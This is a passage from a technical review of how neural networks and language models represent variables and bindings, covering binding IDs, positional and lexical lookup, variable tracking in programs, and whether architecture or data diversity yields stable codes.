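and the model wrongly accepts it. If plausibility lay along (0, 1) instead, the first entry would be −1 and the model would reject the argument.

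This is good evidence that form and content can interfere inside a model, but it does not confirm Yang and colleagues' explanation. Plausibility is a property of a whole statement, whereas the trace in the ABA task is information about which token fills a variable, and random tokens have no plausibility. The missing experiment would use meaningful items whose usual associations conflict with the rule, and test whether errors increase with the size of the trace.

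### More examples, smaller models and other formats

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples in the prompt increased. The heads were already working before the models became accurate, and each head's causal contribution grew by up to eight times between one example and ten. Copying internal vectors between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt, and from 1% to 56% with none. A model that fails with one example in its prompt may therefore have the right mechanism but use it too weakly.

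The later stages can also take a different form. Li and Webb trained much smaller transformers on the ABA task alone and found three symbol abstraction heads, all in the first layer, with the same attention patterns and the same kind of similarity matrix. They did not find the other two kinds of head. Instead, the vector at the end of the prompt held the unfinished example's A and B tokens in separate subspaces (sets of directions). The later layers appeared to rotate these subspaces under one rule but not the other.

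Suppose the first half of a vector holds A's token, the second half holds B's, and the output layer reads only the second half. For "wo fe" under ABB, the network can leave the vector unchanged and output "fe". Under ABA, a rotation moves "wo" into the second half. Li and Webb trained decoders on one rule and tested them on the other, and the results fit this account. The decoders tracked the variable in the early layers and the right answer in the later layers, with the change occurring in the middle layers. The evidence for a rotation specifically is weaker, since it comes from the path of the vectors in a plot of principal components.

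Stability across tokens also differs from stability across prompt formats. Yang and colleagues found that heads with high symbolic induction scores were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.82), while the correlation with ordinary induction heads was only 0.13. A function vector is a summary of a task that a model computes from examples, and adding it to another prompt can make the model perform the task.

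*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors can change a model's behaviour and yet differ between input formats, according to the summary in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026). A successful intervention therefore does not establish an invariant code, even if it succeeds again on fresh data. Yang and colleagues wrote all their prompts in one format, so their results do not show whether Llama3-70B would use the same code for "first item" if the examples were laid out differently.

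### Binding IDs

The ABA task requires a model to infer a rule, but everyday text more often requires it to track which things belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that a model marks both members of each pair with an abstract label specific to that pair, called a binding ID, and answers the question by finding the country whose ID matches Bob's.

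In their account, the model attaches the label by simple addition:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here *e* is the entity (Alice), *a* is the attribute (France) and *k* is the number of the pair. The vectors *f* represent the content, and the vectors *b* are the binding IDs. Changing the content changes the sum but leaves the binding ID the same.

Feng and Steinhardt first tested whether the vector at a country's position contains everything the model uses about that country. They ran LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model, on two texts about different people and countries, then replaced the vectors for the first country in one text with those for the first country in the other. If the first country in the other text was Kenya, the model should now place Alice in Nairobi and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results matched this prediction, and swapping the vectors for people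 also worked as predicted.

Next they exchanged the IDs without touching the content. They could not isolate an ID, but they could estimate the difference between two IDs by averaging over 500 samples:

$$\Delta_A(1)=b_A(1)-b_A(0)$$

Suppose France in the first pair is (3, 1, 0) and Thailand in the second is (1, 3, 1), where the last entry is the ID. The difference between their IDs, Δ, is (0, 0, 1). Adding Δ to France and subtracting it from Thailand gives (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0), so Thailand now has Alice's ID. The table shows the percentage of LLaMA-30b's answers that still matched the original text, after correcting for the model's general bias towards some answers over others.

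| | No change | IDs of countries exchanged | IDs of people exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Question about the second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

Exchanging one set of IDs reversed nearly all the answers, and exchanging both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt averaged Δ over many names and countries, and it still worked on individual texts, so the difference between two IDs hardly depends on the particular name or country.

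The IDs also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the model's own IDs and replaced them with differences between IDs estimated from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 80% with IDs from texts about favourite foods, 71% with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, and only 47% with IDs from texts that paired people with whole-sentence biographies. Chance was 33%.

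Feng and Steinhardt also found a task without binding IDs. In a multiple-choice question with the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", the model has to bind each letter to its option. They tested a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. They copied vectors from a prompt with the letters swapped, but only those for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it. This changed the model's answers almost completely. "Negative" belonged to the first pair in both prompts, so if its vector had been content plus an ID, it would have been the same in both, and copying it would have changed nothing. The vector must have contained the letter itself. This is closer to a joint code than to a stable key, so a model can use abstract labels for one task and direct links for another.

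### Labels, order and content in longer lists

A binding ID labels a pair, whereas a variable such as "first item" is a place in a rule. The two coincide if the label means "first pair". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) pointed out that when each entity has one attribute, the binding ID and the order of appearance are interchangeable. It found a subspace that mainly encodes order and is crucial to binding.

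Feng and Steinhardt had tested for position differently. They changed the position signal that later computations use, so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. This result shows that the model does not look up a pair by the current positions of its vectors. But the model had already written those vectors before the change, and they could still have contained "first pair", so the two findings are compatible.

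With more pairs, order becomes unreliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts with up to 20 groups of entities, and two of those models on ten kinds of text. They used pairs of prompts to separate three ways of finding an answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model fetches its answer.

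| What the copied vector contains | Name of the mechanism | Answer from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Second group" | Positional | Jam |
| "Ann" | Lexical | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Reflexive | Pie |

Without any copying, the answer is tea. A positional lookup finds a group by its place in the list, and a lexical lookup finds it by the word in the question. A reflexive lookup uses a pointer that the model has already retrieved to go straight to the answer word. This helps with questions such as "Who loves tea?", because attention in these models only runs backwards. When the model processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so it cannot store "tea" beside "Tim".

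The reflexive result could also have arisen if the copied vector held the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first. Copying at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", so the vector held a pointer, which had no target in the first prompt. Copying one layer later, after the model had fetched the word, did produce "cod".

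In lists of 20 groups, position alone controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the score of group *i* as a sum of three terms:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R]$$

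Here *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>* are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out, the *w*'s are learned weights, and a square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the position. With a weight of 10 and a width of 0.5, the correct group gets 7.98 from this term and its neighbour gets 1.08. With a width of 3, they get nearly equal values of 1.33 and 1.26.

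They fitted the formula to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on texts about musical tastes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions of answers averaged 0.95. A model that used only the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for a uniform guess over all groups. (These scores describe the model's answers after the copying, so they do not mean that position is useless in ordinary reading.)

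The positional code is the most like a stable key because it is independent of content. The code for "second group" is the same whether the group contains Ann or Joe. However, neighbouring positions have similar codes, so the model can still retrieve the wrong item, a problem Smolensky identified with keys that are not distinct enough.

Falling back on content does not make a model less systematic, because a lexical lookup, which matches the name in the question with the same name in the text, can work for any name the model can tell apart from the others. The ESBN also finds its keys by comparing contents. However, the lexical mechanism weakened when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may be why language models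 often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Following variables through a program

Computer programs offer a more literal case of variable binding. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters only on short programs, each with 16 assignments and a final query. For example, if b = 8, q = b and z = q, the answer to a query for z is 8. The network had to follow up to four such steps and ignore assignments that led elsewhere. It answered the query correctly in more than 99.9% of new programs. The task requires the kind of chained lookup that Rocha and colleagues found missing from the ESBN's tasks. However, all 26 letters and ten digits had appeared in training.

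To trace the number through the network, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and copied vectors from the altered program into the original, one position at a time. When the copied vector carried the number, the answer changed to the new digit. In most programs the number passed from the 8 to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the query. These steps took place mainly in layers 6 to 9. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents different links of a chain in a similar way.

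In programs whose answer was on the first line, the first layer often moved the number straight to the end of the program, without passing it along the chain of variables. The network had learned early in training to answer with the number on the first line, which often worked because long chains tend to begin there. It kept this shortcut after learning to follow variables. The network therefore reached its accuracy of over 99.9% with two methods, one of which does not use variables.

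Wu and colleagues also looked for separate codes for names and numbers. They took the vector at the right-hand side of an assignment, such as the 8 in b = 8, and reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 principal components. They used one classifier to select the 10 components that best identified the number, and another to select the 26 that best identified the name on the left. The name is not part of the token 8, so attention must have brought it there from an earlier position. Swapping only the number components between programs changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08%.

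The exchanges show that the network uses these components. They are also good evidence that the code for "b" is largely separate from the code for 8, although roughly one exchange in eight failed. The experiment does not test names that were absent from the training data.

### The 26 clusters in Qwen2.5-7B

*Syntax vs. Semantics* reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model. The clusters mentioned earlier come from 1,000 random programs with the variables a to z. The layer 20 vectors from the places where a program referred to a variable formed 26 distinct clusters, one for each letter.

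The choice of dimensions favours this result, but the choice of position matters more. Wu and colleagues looked for the name at the position of the value, where it could only have arrived through binding. The Qwen vectors come from the letter's own position, so a model that simply retained the token it had just received would also produce 26 clusters, even if it had never linked any letter to a number. Repeating the analysis at the input layer would show how much of the separation exists before any attention.

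The clusters also represent names, not places in a rule. The rule in these programs is to return the value of whichever name the query contains, so "the name in the query" is a place that names such as v and z can fill. In "ga ti ga", the equivalent of a cluster would be a group containing the vectors for every occurrence of "ga", which is a code for an entity.

One can also treat the letter as the variable and its number as the value, as in x = 7. Key stability then means that the code for v is the same whether v holds 3 or 8, and that the model uses this code to find the number. The clusters are consistent with a stable code in the selected dimensions, but they provide no evidence that the model uses it to find the number, because the study does not report swapping these codes between programs.

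The study's causal evidence concerns attention heads. Removing the eight heads that attend most strongly from a variable's use to its definition lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on filling in missing variable names in Python code from 0.890 to 0.853. Removing eight random heads lowered it to 0.882. The eight selected heads therefore help the model find definitions, but the experiment did not involve the 30 dimensions behind the clusters. One could test these dimensions by exchanging them between two programs, as Wu and colleagues did with their components, and checking whether the model returns the other variable's number.

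## Whether network design or training data makes codes stable

Researchers explain stable codes in two ways. One is that a network can learn them from little data only if its design keeps variables apart from values. The other is that ordinary networks learn them too, if their training data vary enough. The ESBN, which has a separate memory for variables, learned its rules from two to five images. Llama3-70B has no such memory, but training on an enormous amount of text gave it codes for variables that depend only slightly on the tokens that fill them. Taylor Webb was first author of the 2021 ESBN paper and a co-author of the 2026 study that supports the second explanation.

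### The case for building the separation in

The Neural Turing Machine reads and writes its memory freely, so in principle it could reserve one row for each variable and store the current value there. Webb and colleagues grant this in the 2021 paper, but argue that such a scheme does not emerge in practice from limited training, whereas the ESBN has it from the start. In the 2023 review, Webb and colleagues write that memory networks whose controller receives the embeddings can develop separate codes for variables, but need roughly ten times as much training data and generalise less well. They add that young children typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples.

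The 2021 results fit that claim, because the other designs also coped with new images after training on 15 images. On identity rules, the Neural Turing Machine scored 98.2% with all 100 images in training, 97.8% with 50, 93.9% with 15 and 64.9% with five. The number of training problems hardly changed, so most of the drop must come from having fewer images. The distribution-of-three results are less informative, because the training set also shrank sharply when the number of images fell from 15 to five.

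### A new filler in every story

The 2021 paper contrasts its results with an earlier success. In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained networks on short computer-generated stories set in a coffee shop, with six roles such as poet, drink and customer. After each story, the network had to name the filler of one role. Every word was a random vector of 50 numbers, so the vectors contained no information about which words could fill which roles.

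When each role had only six possible fillers in training, all four networks scored 0% on stories with new fillers, below the 2.3% expected by chance. They always answered with a filler from training, despite training on more than 55,000 stories. When Chen and colleagues instead generated a new random vector for every filler in every story, two of the networks learned to answer questions about all six roles. They were a simplified Neural Turing Machine and Fast Weights, a recurrent network with a second set of weights that change quickly. Both have a memory outside the recurrent state. The LSTM learned only the role whose filler always came at the same point in the story, and the plain recurrent network learned none.

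The Neural Turing Machine came to favour particular memory slots for each role. It wrote the poet's name to certain slots and read from the same slots when asked about the poet. A slot's address does not change with the name stored in it, so the network had a stable code for a variable without anyone designing that code. Chen and colleagues inferred this code from where the network read and wrote, but did not swap slots to see whether the answers changed.

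Another test used 1,000 familiar fillers. Each was kept out of one of four roles during training, then appeared only in that role during testing. Both memory networks scored 100%. No network consistently handled test stories that presented the same events in a different order. The training stories in that experiment all had one order, so a slot that seemed to be "for the poet" may have been for whoever is mentioned at a certain point.

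Filler variety and network design both mattered here. The same memory networks failed with six fillers per role, and the networks without a memory failed even with unlimited fillers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a larger LSTM might have succeeded, since theirs had only 50 units. They also left open how many fillers are enough.

### Equality learned from random vectors

Marcus's argument against simple networks depended on how the input represents an item. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) accept the argument for networks that give each item, or each yes-or-no property, its own input unit. But they point out in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that modern networks represent items as vectors in which every entry is active. Training on some items therefore adjusts all the weights that a new item will use.

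They gave a feedforward network with one hidden layer pairs of random vectors and trained it to say whether the two were the same. No test vector had appeared in training. The network needed upwards of 1,000 pairs to become nearly perfect. A solution that works for any vectors exists, and Geiger and colleagues write one down. Hidden units with ReLU activation compute the positive part of each difference, in both directions, and the output adds them up:

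$$\sum_i\big[\max(0,a_i-b_i)+\max(0,b_i-a_i)\big]=\sum_i|a_i-b_i|$$

The sum of the absolute differences between two vectors is zero only if the vectors are equal. If "wo" is (1, 3) and "fe" is (5, 0), then "wo wo" gives 0 and "wo fe" gives 4 + 3 = 7. This network has no key and retrieves nothing. Like Marcus's copy circuit, it applies one operation to every value.

For ABA they trained an LSTM only on correct sequences, 380 of them, built from 20 items. It learned to continue sequences that began with an unseen item, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, so it saw the same 380 many times. The networks in their main results used item vectors with two entries. Twenty random points cover much of a small two-dimensional region, so a new item probably had close neighbours in training. A new item would not have close neighbours with the 50-entry vectors that Chen and colleagues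 used.

In a harder task, the network had to decide whether two pairs had the same relation, both "same" or both "different". A network trained from scratch needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best score. Geiger and colleagues then took a network already trained on simple equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It scored above chance with no further training and was almost perfect within 2,000 examples. They wired the three copies together by hand, so the reduction in training examples came from the design. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a network which generalises on this task learns to compute the same three steps, if one looks for them in patterns across units rather than in single units.

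### A proof about symbols that never occur in training

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied the question mathematically, using "template tasks" that include all four of the ESBN's tasks. They proved that a fully connected network, one with no attention or other special structure, fails on symbols absent from training no matter how much data it gets.

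A network might have a separate input unit for each syllable in each position, such as "wo" in first place, "wo" in second place and "fe" in second place. If it is trained only on pairs of other syllables, these three units are never active in training, so the network does not learn that the two "wo" units stand for the same syllable. It then cannot tell "wo wo" from "wo fe". The success of Geiger and colleagues is consistent with this, because their vectors had no unused entries.

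Transformers compare items with each other, and for them Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the opposite. If *n* is the number of training examples, the error on unseen symbols is, with probability of about 1 − δ, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

Here *C* is a constant and ρ, which measures diversity, is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears in a problem. In same/different with *V* symbols, a given symbol appears in a "different" problem with probability 2/*V*, so ρ is *V*/2, or 1 for two images, 50 for 100 images and 5,000 for 10,000. The second term does not shrink when one builds more problems from the same few symbols. The formula therefore expresses the view that training data makes codes stable.

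The proof covers only very wide transformers in which just the last layer learns, and tasks whose answers are numbers rather than symbols. It also gives an upper limit on the error, so it does not establish that a transformer must fail when ρ is small. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that network design helps too. Adding one learned number to each attention head, to strengthen the plain dot product between two tokens, cut the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks. Kerg and colleagues had found the plain dot product helpful for the same reason.

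### Four kinds of variety

Besides accuracy, Li and Webb measured whether varied data produce stable codes. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 Small architecture (12 layers, about 90 million parameters) from scratch on prompts such as "ga ti ga, wo fe", where the ABA rule gives the answer "wo". They measured stability by the flip rate, the share of prompts on which swapping the average ABA and ABB codes makes the network follow the other rule. Unless they say otherwise, they measured it when accuracy first reached 95%.

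| What they varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Near 100% from 500 upwards |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Distinct training prompts (10,000 tokens) | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one variable | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none is |

The results for the number of tokens are the most informative, because the networks with 50 and 100 tokens generalised well to new arrangements, yet the exchange had little effect on their answers. Li and Webb call their solution statistical but do not explain it in detail. The networks may store a separate fact for each token, such as "ga came back from first place", along its own direction. The average over 50 tokens would then contain the fact about "ga" at only about a fiftieth of its full strength, too little to change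 an answer.

But with continued training, the flip rate in the small-vocabulary networks rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. Researchers call such a delayed switch to a more general solution "grokking". A network can therefore develop a stable code even when its training data has little variety, if it trains for long enough.

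The comparison between two and ten rules also changed the length of the patterns. The two-rule networks had ABA and ABB, while the ten-rule networks had five-item patterns such as ABABB and ABCBA. The longer examples may themselves have made a difference.

The low end of the row for training prompts also mixes two causes, having few prompts and meeting unseen tokens. Each prompt contains four different tokens, so 200 prompts use at most 800 of the 10,000 in the vocabulary. This leaves at least 92% of the vocabulary out of training, and a test prompt drawn from the whole vocabulary would almost always contain tokens new to the network. These networks, which were ordinary transformers, fitted their training prompts but failed the test prompts. This is the closest the study comes to a test with held-out entities.

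### Tokens in roles they never had

Li and Webb tied tokens to variables by letting some appear only as A and others only as B in training, then swapped the two groups in the test. Suppose "ga", "li" and "wo" are always A in training, and "ti", "na" and "fe" are always B. A network can then complete "ga ti ga, wo fe" without detecting that "ga" repeats, by learning to answer with the first new syllable whenever the third syllable is an A-type. The reversed prompt "ti ga ti, fe wo" still follows ABA, so the right answer is "fe", but a network using the shortcut takes "ti" in third place as a sign of ABB and answers "wo".

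With 100 tokens, all tied, the networks scored near ceiling on ordinary prompts but failed on reversed ones. With a larger vocabulary, they passed the reversed test at every level of bias. These tokens had never appeared in those roles during training, so the greater variety improved generalisation.

When every token is tied to a type, though, a different shortcut still works after the swap. A network could pick the new syllable of the same type as the third one. In "ti ga ti, fe wo", "ti" and "fe" are both B-type, so the network would correctly answer "fe" without comparing any two syllables in the example. Success at full bias is therefore weaker evidence of a learned rule than success at 50% or 75%, where some tokens have no fixed type.

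The flip rates in this experiment are also hard to reconcile with those in the other experiments. Li and Webb plot the course of training under bias for networks with 100 tokens. If the 98% for untied tokens comes from such networks, it conflicts with the 5% in the vocabulary experiment, which used the same task. They may have measured the 98% later in training, or the bias networks may have benefited from training on five million prompts instead of two million.

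*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes how networks often have codes that separate a role from its filler, but still make mistakes when a word such as "hedgehog", which appeared only as the subject of sentences in training, is used as an object. It suggests that a network may develop the separate codes only for combinations in its training data.

Training on varied rules has a similar limit. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examined a network trained on many small tasks, each with its own rules and outputs of two to eight words. The network could not follow a rule with a shorter or longer output, even when the rule was only to copy. When the researchers left rules with four-word outputs out of training, the network became unreliable on those too, although it had trained on shorter and longer ones.

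### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also removed parts of the transformer that seemed likely to help with variables. One version had separate feedforward weights for each position, so it could not reuse at one position what it learned at another. Another used the same projection for queries, attention keys and attention values. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third version, which replaced the dot product with a small learned network, averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

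They then replaced the transformer with a network that has no attention, which receives the whole prompt as one long vector and passes it through four feedforward blocks. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. On Li and Webb's other task, with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", the attention-free network again matched the transformer at 100%.

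This result is compatible with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues because the two concern different tests. The proof is about symbols absent from training, while Li and Webb drew test tokens from the training vocabulary. Li and Webb's network also looks up every token in one shared table, which the network in the proof lacks, so "ga" has the same vector in every place apart from a position signal.

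The exchange is also less specific in this network. In a transformer, Li and Webb altered only the vector at the third syllable. The attention-free network has no separate vector for each position, so they altered its whole hidden state. A flip rate of 100% means that one direction, the same for all tokens, switches the network between ABA and ABB, but it does not locate a code for the third item. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how such a network implements the mechanism.

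Li and Webb conclude that stable codes depend mainly on data diversity, not architecture. The evidence that diversity matters is good, at least for tokens the network has trained on. The evidence that architecture matters less comes mostly from comparisons at 10,000 tokens and five million prompts, where nearly every design reached the maximum. Differences between designs would be easiest to find with few tokens, and Li and Webb did find one there. With 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task, when the 12-layer network was still at 0%. They suggest that the small network has no room for the statistical solution. Size is part of a network's design, and here reducing it had the same effect as adding data.

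### What was new in each test

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) varied both the training data and the network design. They trained 10-layer transformers on logic puzzles ("If A then B. A. Is B true?") with 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols, then tested them on 100 symbols that had never occurred in training. Every version did well on familiar symbols. The ordinary transformer failed when a puzzle contained even one unseen symbol, even after training on 9,600 others.

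Part of the cause is the table of token vectors, which these networks use both to read and to produce tokens. A withheld token is never the right answer, so training lowers the scores of all withheld tokens in much the same way, and their vectors become so similar that the network can barely distinguish them. Adding a route that copies tokens directly from the prompt to the output let the network with 9,600 symbols handle one unseen symbol, but not puzzles made entirely of unseen symbols. Generalising to those puzzles required a further step, such as freezing the table at its random starting values. All the networks then generalised, and those with the copying route did so more accurately or from fewer symbols.

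Li and Webb's transformers also use one trainable table for reading and producing tokens, and answer with a token. They would probably fail on withheld tokens for the same reason, although nobody has checked. The image networks of 2021 avoided the problem because their encoder could turn any new picture into an embedding, and they answered by choosing among options, so they never had to produce something unseen.

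| | Training entities | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, identity rules | 5 images | Every image | ESBN 99.2%, Neural Turing Machine 64.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, few fillers | 6 per role | Every filler | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, random fillers | New ones in every story | Every filler | Memory networks learned all six roles |
| Chen and colleagues, barred roles | 1,000 fillers | The role of each filler | 100% for memory networks |
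| Geiger and colleagues, same/different | New vectors in every pair | Every vector | Nearly perfect |
| Li and Webb, vocabulary | 50 to 10,000 tokens | The arrangement | Accurate throughout, flip rate from 0% to 100% |
| Li and Webb, all tokens tied | 100 or 10,000 tokens | The role of each token | Failure with 100, success with 10,000 |
| Lazić and colleagues | 150 to 9,600 symbols | One symbol or all of them | Ordinary transformer failed |

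The two positions are about largely different cases. In the 2021 paper, networks learn from very few entities and are tested on new ones. Li and Webb's smallest vocabulary for the ABA task is ten times the size of the hardest 2021 setting, and their networks had trained on the test tokens. They did not include the ESBN. Both claims can be true, because building the separation in could let a network generalise from a handful of entities, while plentiful data could give ordinary networks stable codes for familiar ones. The claims conflict only if they are strengthened to say that a network must have the separation built in, or that design makes no difference.

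### An experiment on one scale

The missing experiment is to train the ESBN, an ordinary transformer and an attention-free network on the same ABA and ABB problems, with 5, 15, 50, 500 and 10,000 entities. Each entity should be a fixed random vector, which rules out the drifting table and help from a picture encoder. At least at first, the networks should choose from a set of possible answers, so that trouble producing an unseen item does not hide a correctly learned rule. Because of the two-layer result, each design needs a small and a large version.

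An experiment has to vary the number of entities separately from the number of distinct prompts. Five entities can fill the four places in one of Li and Webb's prompts in only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways, which makes 240 prompts with two rules. Every network could train on 240 distinct prompts in one condition and on as many as its vocabulary allows in another.

The experimenter would then test each trained network on familiar entities in new arrangements, familiar entities in reversed roles, and entities it has never seen, recording accuracy and the flip rate on all three, again after training well past the point of convergence. If the ESBN stays near 100% accuracy throughout and the others reach that level at, for example, 50 training entities, then networks without the separation need that many to match it. If the others become accurate on unseen entities while their flip rate stays low,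 they generalise without a stable code. If they still fail with 10,000 training entities, the case for design is stronger than the 2021 paper made it.
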